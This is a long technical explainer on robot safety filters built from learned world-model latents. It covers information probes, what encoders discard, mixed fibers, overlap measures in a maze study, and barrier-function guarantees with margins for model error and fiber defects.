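Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy propose estimating the mutual information between an observation and the safety label as a warning sign before anyone deploys a filter. They freeze the part of the encoder that processes single images and train a linear probe on its output. The probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum and converts it into a probability Q that the state is unsafe. Let CE be its cross-entropy, the average of −log Q(correct label) on new data. Then

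$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-\mathrm{CE}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)\ \ge\ H(Y)-\mathrm{CE},$$

where P is the true probability of each label given the observation. The inequality holds because KL divergence is never negative, an argument that *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) traces to Barber and Agakov. Dividing by H(Y) puts the estimate on a scale where 1 means that the observation settles the label.

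| Wax experiment | Color | Infrared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized mutual information | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.853 |
| Plain accuracy | 87.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% |

The accuracies look close because most moments are safe. In the team's evaluation of the full latent, about 90 percent were safe, so a classifier that always predicted "safe" on such data would be about 90 percent accurate. Its predictions would have zero mutual information with the true labels.

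A low value may reflect the limits of the probe rather than the sensor. Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the state is unsafe exactly when they differ. These numbers fully determine the label, but no weighted sum of them separates safe states from unsafe ones, and the best linear probe gives an estimate of zero. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, saw a milder form of this in speech models. Their linear probes gave the highest estimates of word information in a middle layer. The true amount can't rise from one layer to the next, so the estimates rose because the information became easier for a linear probe to read. Probes with more capacity gave higher estimates.

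The wax comparison also favors infrared because the label is a threshold on average infrared brightness. That average is close to a weighted sum of pixels, which suits a linear probe. The robot estimates came from only four test runs, so even a valid lower bound can come out too high by chance.

High values of normalized mutual information can be more dangerously misleading. Suppose 10 percent of all moments are unsafe. The camera shows 99 of every 100 overheated pans clearly, but the hundredth has a lid on and looks exactly like a safe one. The uncertainty about the label is 0.469 bits before seeing the camera image and 0.011 bits after, so the normalized mutual information is 0.976, higher than any value in the wax experiment. A classifier that calls every pan with a lid safe is right 99.9 percent of the time, but it misses every overheated pan with a lid. If a robot spends its day with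 covered pans, the average from the test kitchen doesn't measure how safe it is.

The estimate also uses the present label, so it cannot reveal a prediction gap. In the rice task, an image shows whether rice is on the plate now, so the estimate would be near 1. An engineer would have to replace Y with the outcome of a later tilt to reveal the gap.

In one of the team's own results, the diagnostic ranks two models in the wrong order. The encoder trained with infrared targets scored 0.15, below the camera-only encoder's 0.221, but its filter lifted the pan every time. The probe took one image at a time, whereas the filter used a latent that accumulates a history.

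### Training with a sensor that the robot will not carry

This third world model was trained with a privileged signal, meaning information that is available during training but not when the model is used. Its encoder never received an infrared image, so the data-processing inequality still applies, and the low score of 0.15 is expected. The improvement came from the history of color images, which shows how long the pan has been near the hotplate and whether it has moved away. Combined with knowledge of how wax heats up, this history reveals something about the wax's temperature. Training a model only to reconstruct color images does little to make it retain that information. When the model must also predict infrared images, losing the information causes an error at every pixel.

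*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what a limited family of predictors can extract. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its subject as the plain text, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it. Processing can increase usable information. Here, the infrared targets turned clues scattered across the color history into a form that the classifier and the value function could use. The model also learned that lifting cools the wax, which is why the filter recovered the right response.

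The targets did not determine the exact temperature, so the filter intervened earlier and less consistently than the one with infrared input. If a color history leaves the temperature uncertain by 8 degrees either way, for example, a filter must intervene when its estimate is 8 degrees below the limit to be sure of avoiding overheating. The wax may then be as much as 16 degrees below the limit. The filter with infrared input could wait until the wax was just below the limit.

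Other work finds that privileged signals help. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to shape a world model for safe reinforcement learning and reports better safety and performance than existing methods. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) uses an encoder with privileged inputs to guide one without them, and learns faster on most of its test problems. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves that such signals can make learning more efficient for certain classes of problems. All of these gains are in how well a method uses the available observations.

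A controller can fail when it copies actions that depended on the missing sensor. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) places an agent in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there, but the student can see only a short distance. The student learns to go left half the time and right half the time from the middle, because that is the teacher's behavior averaged over both possible goal locations. It would do better to check one end and turn back if the goal isn't there. In the bottle example, a teacher who feels the weight pours when the bottle is empty and holds still when it is full. A student with only a camera who copies this pours at random, sometimes from full bottles. *RAIL* (2026) addresses the problem by restricting the teacher to information that the student can also recover. The wax filter avoided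 the problem because it used infrared images only as prediction targets, and its backup policy learned from the color-based latent.

Infrared targets help because past color images contain indirect evidence of heat. If nothing in the camera's history depends on whether the bottle holds rice, adding touch as a training target would not help. It might help if the camera had recorded someone filling the bottle.

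### When the observation history is enough

The assumption that rules out both gaps is that observation histories determine safety under every action the controller may take. Let S(x,u) be 1 if the system is safe now and stays safe when the controller takes action u and then follows its backup policy, and 0 otherwise. Whenever two states x and x′ are both possible after the same history, the assumption requires

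$$S(x,u)=S(x',u)\quad\text{for every permitted action }u.$$

The history may still leave much about the state unknown. For example, the color of the bottle's contents can stay unknown as long as it doesn't affect whether anything spills.

Whether a sensor is sufficient depends on which actions are permitted. If the arm can never tilt the bottle far enough for rice to slide out, the camera is sufficient. A controller with a wider range of motion needs a better sensor for the same constraint, so a filter that worked with one controller may have a prediction gap with another.

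Recordings can disprove the assumption. With an infrared camera in the laboratory, an engineer can look for two moments with nearly the same color history where the same action is followed by overheating in only one case. Failing to find such a pair proves little, since the dataset may not contain one, and without the infrared camera the engineer might not recognize it. Support for the assumption has to come from physics, for instance an argument that the starting temperature and the time over the hotplate determine the temperature of the wax.

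A controller can stay safe without knowing its exact state. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot flying toward a wall with two doors, one at heights between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. The robot receives one height reading, which is wrong by exactly 1, but it never learns in which direction. If it remembers the reading, updates it as it moves, and changes height until the updated value is 1.5, its true height is either 0.5 or 2.5. Both heights lie within a door, so the robot passes safely without knowing which door it used. In general, a controller can track every state that is still possible and choose an action that is safe in all of them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) does this for finite models and needs to know only which transitions are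 possible, not how likely they are.

Holding the bottle still is safe whether or not there is rice inside, but a robot that always holds still never pours anything. When a car has worn brakes and there is a hidden ditch on an unknown side, no action is safe whichever side the ditch is on, and memory doesn't help. Both methods also start from a given model of the system, so they don't have to learn which hidden conditions exist.

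In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) apply worst-case reasoning to learned latents. Their robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, and the egg may flip depending on its mass and the oil on the spatula, neither of which the robot observes. A world model trained on many eggs predicts a range of outcomes for each motion, and the filter plans against the worst plausible outcome instead of averaging over the range. This cut failures on the real robot from 44 to 13 percent. The method can guard only against variation that affected the recordings, so it does not cover kinds of egg absent from training. It can also be more cautious than necessary because it chooses the worst outcome afresh at every step, even though an egg's mass stays the same throughout.

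A controller may also be able to get missing information by acting. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) combines movements that gather information with a filter that works on the estimated distribution of states. A robot with a touch sensor could lift the bottle upright and sense its weight before deciding whether to tilt it. This works only if some safe action makes the hidden difference show up in a sensor reading, and a robot with only a camera may have no such action.

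## What the encoder throws away

A latent can omit a hazard that the camera shows clearly. An encoder compresses its input, and training shapes it to keep whatever information lowers the loss. Many of these losses have no safety term, so the encoder keeps safety information only if it helps with something else the loss measures. In the wax experiment, for example, information about heat became more useful for lowering the loss once training also required infrared predictions.

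### What each training goal rewards

Many world models learn by reconstruction. A decoder redraws the image from the latent, and the loss adds up the squared error over all pixels. Every pixel has equal weight, so a hazard that covers few pixels has little effect on the loss. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a pothole covers 16 of the 16,384 pixels in a 128 by 128 image. Leaving the pothole out adds at most 16 to the loss, while an error of 0.04 in every pixel adds 26. If the latent is too small to keep both the pothole and the road-surface detail that would remove this error, the encoder reduces the loss more by keeping the detail. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) reports that irrelevant detail can dominate the training objective in visually complex scenes, and *TaskSense* (2026) reports that performance drops substantially when the objects that matter fill only a small part of the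 image.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) has no decoder. It trains an encoder f and a predictor g together to make

$$\|g(f(o_t))-f(o_{t+1})\|^2$$

small, where $o_t$ is the observation at time t. For a machine that acts, g also receives the action. On its own this loss has a useless solution, in which the encoder maps every image to the same latent and the predictor is always right, so engineers add a regularization term that keeps the latents spread out. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes the result as a latent that keeps what helps to predict another latent and discards what cannot be predicted.

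That description suggests that a JEPA must lose a traffic light that changes at random. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that it depends on what else the latent contains. They prove that an ideally trained encoder compares whole sets of features. Among the sets S that exactly fill the latent, it keeps one with the largest

$$I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big),$$

the mutual information between the present values of the features and their next values.

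Suppose the light turns red or green at random at every step, and a cyclist moves at a given step exactly when the light was green at the step before. The road surface (dark or pale) and the roadside (fence or no fence) differ between drives but never change during a drive. Each of these features takes one bit.

| Features kept | Room needed | Information about their own next values |
|---|---|---|
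| Light | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Cyclist | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Light and cyclist | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Road surface and fence | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The light and the cyclist are useful only together. But an encoder with room for two bits does best by keeping the road surface and the fence, so it drops the light and the cyclist, the two things a driver needs to watch.

In an earlier experiment that Levy and colleagues review, a model of the video game Pong kept the slowly changing score and suppressed the ball. In their own tests, adding a loss for one feature also strengthened a feature predictively linked to it and weakened competing features. A safety label for one hazard could therefore push information about another hazard out of a small latent space.

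A third kind of training goal is inverse dynamics, which means predicting the machine's action from the latents before and after it. This favors information about things the machine controls. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, using a game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 random transitions, froze them, and trained a controller on each encoder's latents. The encoder trained by inverse dynamics recorded the fruit's position poorly, because that position isn't needed to work out how the paddle moved. Its controller learned more slowly and scored lower. They make the same point about a car, which doesn't control the color of a stoplight.

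Adding a loss for predicting the reward does not fix this in general. Rakelly and colleagues construct a problem in which the encoder merges two states that have the same immediate reward but different best actions. The encoder still satisfies both the inverse dynamics and reward prediction objectives.

They also found that models can fail when they predict the next latent without receiving the action as input. When the paddle had a gripper that a single action could open or close, the gripper's next state could not be predicted from the present state, so the encoder dropped the gripper's state. They prove that if the predictor also receives the action, the latent with the most information about the next latent is sufficient for the best policy under any reward function. The proof assumes recordings that reach every state, perfect optimization, a fully observed state and no limit on what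 the latent can hold.

Some models learn only to predict rewards or the value of a situation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something needed to choose a safe action. If a vehicle's reward counts only the parcels it delivers, recording how close the vehicle came to a pedestrian doesn't help the encoder predict that reward. Safety labels have a similar limit, as in the cycle lane example.

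Information that the encoder keeps can also be lost later, as the model predicts future latents. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (Kwon, Delavari and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a single trained driving model. A probe could rank a scene with an obstacle above a clear one 85 percent of the time from the encoder's latents, but only 71 percent of the time after the model had predicted 15 steps ahead.

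### Losing the direction that needs control

An encoder can reach its minimum training loss even when its latent omits the unstable modes that a controller must correct. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove this for next-latent prediction in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*. A mode is a direction in the state space along which the system multiplies any deviation by a fixed factor at each step, and it is unstable if that factor is greater than 1. A pole balanced upright has an unstable mode, since a slight tilt grows into a fall unless a controller corrects it.

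A simplified version of one of their examples has an unstable coordinate $x_1$, a stable coordinate $x_2$ and a push a that affects both:

$$x_1'=1.25\,x_1+a,\qquad x_2'=0.85\,x_2+0.6\,a,$$

where the primes mark the next values. Let the latent be z = $x_2$/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of $x_2$ in the data. Then z′ = 0.85z + 0.6a/σ, so a predictor that receives z and a makes no error at all. The regularizer in the paper pushes the latents toward a standard bell curve. If $x_2$ is normally distributed around zero, z already follows that curve. Both parts of the loss are then at their minimum, but $x_1$ plays no part in the latent.

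No controller can stabilize the system from this latent alone. Two starting points with the same $x_2$ and with values of $x_1$ that differ by 0.01 have equal latents, so the controller applies the same push to both, and their next latents are equal too. This repeats at every step, while the gap in $x_1$ grows by a quarter per step and exceeds 1 after 21 steps. The controller can bring at most one of the two back to zero.

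The proof shows only that training can end this way, but the recordings can make it more likely. Toso and colleagues trained an encoder with a one-number latent on a system with these two modes. They made the starting points 30 times more spread out along the stable direction than along the unstable one, reasoning that operators who avoid failure rarely stray far in the dangerous direction. The learned model's main direction was far from the unstable one, and the resulting controller failed.

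Their remedy is endpoint inverse dynamics, in which another network must recover a sequence of H actions from the first and last latents. If it always succeeds, two different action sequences from the same start must end in different latents. For linear systems, this means the encoder keeps every direction in which the actions can move the state within H steps, provided the recorded actions are varied enough.

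This guarantee covers an unstable mode only if the actions can reach that mode in H steps, and exact recovery requires the latent to have at least as many numbers as the action sequence. In the two-coordinate example, one push moves the state along a single slanted line, which is not the unstable direction. Two pushes can reach every direction, but then the latent needs two numbers, so it doesn't compress the two-coordinate state. The team used the loss as an incentive and did not require it to reach zero.

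The endpoint inverse dynamics loss still made a large difference in simulation. In one task, the encoder received camera images of a cart balancing a pole and the measured state of both. The team linearized each learned model around the upright position, computed a controller from it, and ran ten trials of 300 steps. The controller never succeeded with the standard loss and always succeeded with the new one. In another task, a two-legged walker moved forward 9.15 metres on average with the new loss and less than 0.7 metres with the standard one. A planner that used the true simulator reached 14.43 metres.

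In the cart experiment, a planner that samples many action sequences and replans at every step succeeded in all ten trials with either loss. With the standard loss, the encoder and model evidently kept enough information about the pole for that planner, but the model did not accurately describe how small tilts grow.

### Every filter errs on a mixed fiber

Recovering actions preserves information only about what the actions can influence, and many hazards, like the falling fruit, are outside the machine's control. The effect of lost information on a safety filter can be described exactly, whatever caused the loss. Let Φ(x) be the latent that the sensors and encoder produce for state x. In a mixed fiber, two states x and x′ share a latent, Φ(x) = Φ(x′) = z, and an action u is safe from x but unsafe from x′.

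Any filter that uses only the latent and the proposed action is a rule r(z,u) that accepts or refuses u. Since Φ(x) = Φ(x′) = z, the decision is the same for both states. The filter is wrong about x′ if it accepts u and wrong about x if it refuses. As with the hidden ditch, a filter that randomizes is still wrong about at least one of the two states with probability at least 1/2.

The proof holds for any r, so only a different encoder can avoid the error, and only if the sensors distinguish the two states. Conversely, if no fiber is mixed for any action, a filter with no errors exists. It sets r(z,u) to the correct decision for any one state on the fiber of z, which is also correct for every other state on that fiber.

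### Every constraint, or a named one

An encoder can merge any number of states and still capture a single named constraint, as long as it never merges a state the constraint allows with one it forbids. To capture every possible constraint, it cannot merge any two reachable states, because some constraint allows one and forbids the other, and no test on their shared latent can enforce that constraint. An encoder that merges no reachable states does capture every constraint in principle, because each latent then identifies a single state.

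Merging states reduces the number of failure sets the latent can express. A system with N states has 2ᴺ possible failure sets. If the encoder has K different outputs, the latent can express only the 2ᴷ sets made of whole fibers, which are groups of states with the same output. In the original vehicle example, the encoder mapped four states to two outputs, "far" and "near", so it could express 4 of the 16 failure sets. Two of those 4 are trivial, since one forbids every state and the other forbids none.

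It matters which comes first, the constraint or the encoder. If someone names the constraint first, a very small latent may be enough. For the rule against hitting the wall, the four vehicles fall into three groups:

| Vehicle | Actions that leave a way out |
|---|---|
| Far, good brakes | drive on, brake |
| Far, worn brakes | brake |
| Near, good brakes | brake |
| Near, worn brakes | none |

An encoder with three outputs can therefore support a perfect filter for this rule, even though it gives the same latent point to a vehicle with worn brakes far from the wall and a vehicle with good brakes close to the wall. Both must brake, so the filter can treat them alike. But this latent space can't be used to enforce a rule against driving on worn brakes. To cover both rules, the encoder has to keep its fibers unmixed for each.

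Rakelly and colleagues similarly define sufficiency relative to a chosen set of reward functions. Their result for all reward functions does not contradict the counting argument, because it allows the encoder to drop noise that is independent at every step. The latent could not show whether the system was violating a constraint on that noise, but a filter would lose nothing, because no action could change whether the violation occurred.

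### Measuring the loss without knowing the state

Checking directly for mixed fibers requires the true state, as does computing the fiber defect, which is the largest drop in true safety between states on one fiber. Recorded transitions can't be compared within a fiber either, because a latent is a list of continuous numbers and two transitions almost never share exactly the same one. Mootz and colleagues therefore sort labeled transitions into cells of similar latents and similar actions. They call an action a hazard if it leads to a failure, either directly or while the backup policy brakes afterwards. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard.

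In an invented dataset of 100 safe transitions and 20 hazards, cells B and C contain 50 of the safe transitions and some of the hazards, so the overlap is 50 percent.

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |
| D | 0 | 10 |

The overlap is also the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter can refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard. Such a filter must refuse every cell that contains a hazard, here B, C and D, including the safe transitions in those cells. It can accept every other cell, so it doesn't have to refuse any more safe transitions.

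A single hazard in a cell has the same effect on the overlap as nine. If the filter may miss one hazard in 20, it can accept cell B and refuse only 20 percent of the safe transitions. The overlap can therefore overstate the share of safe transitions that a filter must refuse when it is allowed to miss a few hazards.

### Three encoders in a maze

The same paper measured the overlap in the simulated maze where a ball rolls toward a goal. The ball's sensors report its position and velocity. A block sits in a random part of the maze in each run, and only the camera shows it. All encoders received two consecutive images and the sensor readings. The recordings covered 3,000 runs of random pushes, and about 17 percent of the transitions were hazards.

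The team compared three latents:

- The planner latent has 192 numbers and comes from a world model trained without safety labels, by next-latent prediction and endpoint inverse dynamics.
- The jointly trained latent comes from the same kind of model with an added loss for predicting the safety label.
- The safety latent has 20 numbers and comes from a separate encoder that learns from the outcomes of the recorded actions, namely the safety label and the braking time. The planner continues to use the original world model.

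The team trained the same small classifier on each latent and calibrated it to accept a hazard with a probability of at most 2 percent. They also built 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in a pair have the same ball position, velocity, goal and action, but the block is in a different place, so the action is safe in one scene and a hazard in the other. A filter separates a pair if it accepts the action where it is safe and refuses it where it is a hazard.

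| | Planner latent | Jointly trained | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Scene pairs in one cell | 100% | 98% | 9% |
| Scene pairs separated by the filter | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |

The planner latent retained almost no information about where the block was. For a typical pair, moving the block changed this latent by about a hundred-thousandth of the usual distance between hazard scenes from different pairs. The filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, so it never distinguished between the two scenes in a pair.

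This world model was trained with the remedy for lost unstable modes, which probably explains the result. Recovering the pushes requires the ball's position and velocity, which the encoder received directly. The pushes do not move the block, and the block contributes little to recovering them.

All three filters accepted about 2 percent of the hazards, so the overall rate does not reveal the problem. For example, if 100 of 1,000 hazards involve the block, a filter that accepts 15 of those and 5 of the others still has an overall rate of 2 percent. A filter can judge hazards from the walls using the ball's position and velocity, so including them in the rate hides the failures with the block.

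The scene pairs are the strongest evidence in the study, because only the block differs within a pair. The overlap depends on how many cells the latent is divided into. The table uses 100 latent cells and nine groups of actions. With 50 latent cells, the safety latent's overlap rises to between 0.52 and 0.54, and with 200 it falls to 0.37. The planner latent's overlap is at least 0.97 with 50 cells and at most 0.86 with 200. Any latent would have an overlap of 1 with a single cell and 0 with a separate cell for every transition. A value of 0.45 therefore means little alone, but the safety latent had the lowest overlap at all three cell counts.

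The number of refusals also depends on how the encoder represents the information it keeps. The same small classifier refused 26 percent of safe actions when given the true state, which includes the block's position, and 16 percent when given the safety latent. The true state is complete, so the safety encoder must also have put the information into a form that the classifier could use more easily.

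### What the encoders did to the planner

The team then ran the planner with each filter in 150 simulated episodes. In 109 of them the ball could reach the goal without passing the block. The table gives goals and stopped runs as shares of those 109, and contacts as shares of all 150.

| Filter | Goal reached | Stopped short | Wall contact | Block contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
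| True state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Safety latent | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the safety latent, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and the share of episodes with a contact fell from 48 to 7 percent. The share was lower still with the other two latents, at 4 percent for the planner latent and 1 percent for the jointly trained one, partly because their filters stopped the ball in most episodes. The filters' block contacts differed by only a few episodes, which is too little to rank them.

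Adding labels to the world model barely helped, which is surprising because the encoder had both the images and the labels. Mootz and colleagues gave the label loss the same weight as the original loss, so a higher weight might have preserved the block. They trained the planner latent and the jointly trained latent once each, in one maze with one kind of world model, so the designs might rank differently in other systems.

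Engineers can add a separate encoder without retraining the planner. But the encoder needs labels before training, and training doesn't reward it for keeping information that doesn't affect those labels. If someone later forbids the ball from crossing a painted line, the safety latent may not contain any information about the line.

### Constraints chosen at run time

A user may want to choose the constraint after the robot is deployed. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply an image of the outcome to avoid, such as objects lying in a forbidden part of a table. The system encodes the image and counts the current situation as a failure if the two latents are too similar. It then uses the reachability recursion to avoid situations from which such a failure is inevitable. During training, any image from the world model's dataset can serve as the forbidden one, so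 a single filter learns to handle many constraints.

Similarity between the world model's own latents was a poor measure of how close two states were. Two images can have similar latents because their backgrounds match, for instance, even when the car is in different places. The team therefore trained a projector, a small network that takes a latent and returns a new one. Its training target was a similarity score computed from the true distance between the car's positions in two images.

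The filters were tested with a simulated car and 50 different constraint images, and compared with a latent filter trained for one fixed obstacle.

| Filter | Unsafe states rated safe | Backup avoided failure |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed constraint | 4% | 91% |
| Any constraint, original similarity | 48% | 84% |
| Any constraint, projected similarity | 8% | 92% |
| Any constraint, projected latents only | 11% | 50% |

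The filter missed almost half of the unsafe states without the projector. Adding the projector let a filter that accepts any constraint perform nearly as well as one built for a single constraint. The original latent must have contained the car's position, since the projector recovered it, but not in a form that a simple similarity score could use.

In the version in the last row, the filter received only projected latents, and its backup policy avoided failure from just half of the starting states where failure was avoidable. The projector had learned to compare positions, so it dropped the car's heading. A car pointed at the obstacle and a car pointed away from it could share a latent, which held enough information to detect a collision but not to prevent one. Agrawal and colleagues avoid this by using the projected latents only to measure failure and giving the filter the original latent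 as its input.

On a real robot arm that swept small objects across a table, one such filter recognized a forbidden region that three fixed filters all missed. The region lay between two of those used to train the fixed filters. If engineers know every constraint before training, they can instead build one filter per constraint and combine the relevant ones, as Tabbara and colleagues do for comparison, but each new constraint then needs another filter.

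AnySafe covers one family of constraints. Agrawal and colleagues state that it adapts only to images seen during world-model training and that it needs dense labels, in this case the positions of the car or the objects on the table. A user can choose a new forbidden position without further training, but a rule about an object's temperature would require a projector trained on temperature labels and an original latent that retained temperature information. Toso and colleagues, who trained projectors on top of frozen image encoders, also concluded that a projector can bring out information the encoder has captured but cannot restore what it has discarded.

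## When a proof in the latent space holds for the real system

A safety proof in the latent space can hold for the real system even if the encoder merges states, provided the proof accounts for what the latent leaves out. After an engineer finds a barrier function for the latent model, two errors are still possible. The real latent may not move as the model predicts, and a latent with a high barrier value may belong to an unsafe state. The proof needs a separate margin for each error, and it is useful only if it still shows that some states are safe after subtracting both margins.

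### Latents that no unsafe state shares

Lutkus and colleagues begin by carrying the safe set into the latent space. Let S be the set of safe states, and let a superscript c stand for everything outside a set. The induced safe set is

$$S_z=\big(E(S^{c})\big)^{c}.$$

One builds this set by encoding every unsafe state and keeping only the latents that no unsafe state maps to. Any state that the encoder maps to one of these latents must be safe. A single unsafe state excludes the latent it maps to, even if many safe states map to the same latent.

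In the example of the four vehicles, the latent contains only the distance to the wall. If a vehicle counts as unsafe when both of its actions end at the wall, the only unsafe vehicle is the one near the wall with worn brakes. Its latent is "near", so the induced safe set contains only "far". This also excludes the vehicle near the wall with good brakes, although it could stop in time. If every vehicle with worn brakes counts as unsafe, the induced safe set is empty, because each latent includes a vehicle with worn brakes.

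Computing the set of latents that unsafe states map to requires knowing which states are unsafe and where the encoder maps each one, so the latents alone are not enough. When failure is a simple formula in a few coordinates, the computation may take a line of algebra. When failure means spilled sweets, labeled images supply only a sample of the unsafe states, and an unsafe state missing from the sample may map to a latent that appears safe.

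### The margin for model error

Suppose the controller chooses its action from the latent. Let F(x) be the rate at which the true state then changes, and $f_z(z)$ the rate at which the model expects the latent to change. The latent really changes at the rate ∂E(x)F(x), where ∂E(x) is the matrix of the encoder's slopes at x. Lutkus and colleagues call the model γ-forward-conjugate if

$$\sup_x\ \big\|\partial E(x)F(x)-f_z(E(x))\big\|\ \le\ \gamma.$$

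Here γ is the model error, not the discount factor of earlier sections. The supremum is over every state in the region where the proof should apply, so γ is the worst-case error, whereas training usually minimizes an average error.

Now let φ be a barrier function for the latent model, so that ∇φ(z)·$f_z(z)$ ≥ −αφ(z) for a positive constant α, and let L be the steepest slope of φ. Along the real motion,

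$$\frac{d}{dt}\varphi(E(x))=\nabla\varphi\cdot f_z+\nabla\varphi\cdot\big(\partial E\,F-f_z\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,\varphi(E(x))-L\gamma.$$

The barrier inequality bounds the first term, and the magnitude of the second is at most Lγ, the largest slope, L, times the largest error, γ. If φ falls to −Lγ/α, the right-hand side becomes Lγ − Lγ = 0, so φ can fall no further. The set where φ ≥ −Lγ/α is therefore forward invariant for the real system. For a discrete-time system, the same margin holds if γ bounds the one-step prediction error and α is at most 1.

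The barrier value can drop below zero by at most Lγ/α. The real system is safe if the slightly larger set defined by this bound still lies inside the induced safe set, which a designer can arrange by leaving a buffer. The argument doesn't use a decoder, so the latent doesn't have to retain enough information to reconstruct the image.

Lutkus and colleagues also define a backward version, which converts the predicted latent motion into state motion and compares it with the true motion. The resulting margin has the same form but is often harder to satisfy, because it includes motion that the encoder is designed to discard. Suppose a latent contains only the gap between two cars, and both drive side by side at speed 1. The gap stays constant, so the forward error can be zero, but the backward error is √2 because the model predicts no motion while both cars are moving.

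### Two vehicles that must stay apart

In the safety case study by Lutkus and colleagues, a car that can move in any direction has to stay at least 4.5 units from another car, which drives straight ahead at speed 1. The state has six numbers, which give the position and heading of each car. Their hand-written encoder keeps three numbers, two for the relative position and one for the controlled car's heading, and the latent model receives the other car's constant heading separately. The latent state determines the distance between the cars, so the encoder never maps a safe state and an unsafe state to the same latent state.

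An unknown disturbance can push the controlled car in any direction at a speed of up to 1. The latent model leaves out this disturbance and is otherwise exact, so γ = 1. The barrier is the distance minus 5, which has slope L = 1, and with α = 2 the margin is 1 × 1/2 = 0.5. The distance therefore never falls below 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, which is exactly the limit. In simulation, the disturbance pushed the controlled car toward the other one throughout, and with the ordinary controller the car would have come too close. With the filter, it stayed far enough away and still reached its target.

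The proof of this value of γ assumes a bound on the disturbance and uses an encoder that did not have to be learned. The theorem as stated also requires a bounded set, and the set of states "at least 4.5 apart" is unbounded. Boundedness is there to ensure that the motion continues for all time, which the limited speeds already ensure here. The proof holds for the printed equations, but a physical car with the stated parameters would not follow them, because they divide by the wheel radius where they should multiply by it. With a radius of 0.02 and a top rotation rate of 5, the rim of a real wheel would move at a speed of 0.1, much too slow to keep away from a car driving at 1.

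In a second case study, Lutkus and colleagues did learn the encoder, which compresses the four numbers describing a cart and its balanced pole into two. The goal was stability, so they used a Lyapunov function, which shows that a system settles down, much as a barrier function shows that it stays safe. They estimated γ as 0.0183 by checking a grid of states, but the error could be larger between grid points, and they say the result is not a rigorous verification.

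### When safety varies along a fiber

The induced safe set treats a fiber as either safe or unsafe. Mootz and colleagues instead measure how much safety varies along it, in *Latent Safety Filters*. Let R be the set of states that the system can reach under its controller, and choose a reference state $x_z$ on each reachable fiber. The fiber defect is

$$D(z)=\sup_{x\in E^{-1}(z)\cap R}\big(h(x_z)-h(x)\big),$$

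where $E^{-1}(z)$ is the fiber of z. It is the largest drop in true safety from the reference state to another reachable state with the same latent. States safer than the reference don't add to it. Let D without an argument stand for the largest defect on any reachable fiber. The theorem then states that at all times

$$h(x(t))\ \ge\ -\Big(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha}+D\Big).$$

It needs all of the following:

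1. The controller uses only the current latent, the encoder is a fixed function with continuous slopes, and the equations of motion have a unique solution that continues for all time.
2. The function φ is smooth and satisfies the barrier inequality for the latent model, with a constant α > 0, at every reachable latent.
3. The slope of φ is at most L at those latents.
4. The model error is at most γ at every reachable state.
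5. The largest defect D is finite.
6. The barrier does not overstate the safety of the reference states, so φ(z) ≤ h($x_z$) on every reachable fiber. Mootz and colleagues call this calibration, which is unrelated to conformal calibration.
7. The system starts where φ ≥ −Lγ/α.

The proof is short. The argument about model error shows that φ(E(x(t))) ≥ −Lγ/α at all times. Let z be the current latent. The current state and the reference state $x_z$ lie on the same fiber, so

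$$h(x(t))\ \ge\ h(x_z)-D(z)\ \ge\ \varphi(z)-D(z)\ \ge\ -\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha}-D.$$

The first step uses the definition of the defect, the second uses calibration, and the third uses the bound on φ.

The choice of reference state doesn't affect φ(z) − D(z), as long as φ(z) equals h($x_z$). A safer reference raises the barrier value and the defect by the same amount, so the difference is always the lowest true safety on the fiber. If the reference is the least safe state, the defect is zero and φ is a certificate without any correction, but the designer has to know which of the merged states is the least safe.

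### Shifting the barrier

The theorem's lower bound on h is zero or negative. A bound of −0.13, for example, limits how serious a violation can be but doesn't rule one out.

To get a safety guarantee, the designer subtracts both margins from the barrier in advance. Let m = Lγ/α + D, and suppose the shifted barrier φ − m also satisfies the barrier inequality. By the argument about model error, φ − m never falls below −Lγ/α if it starts above that value, so φ never falls below D. Then h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ 0, so the real system stays safe.

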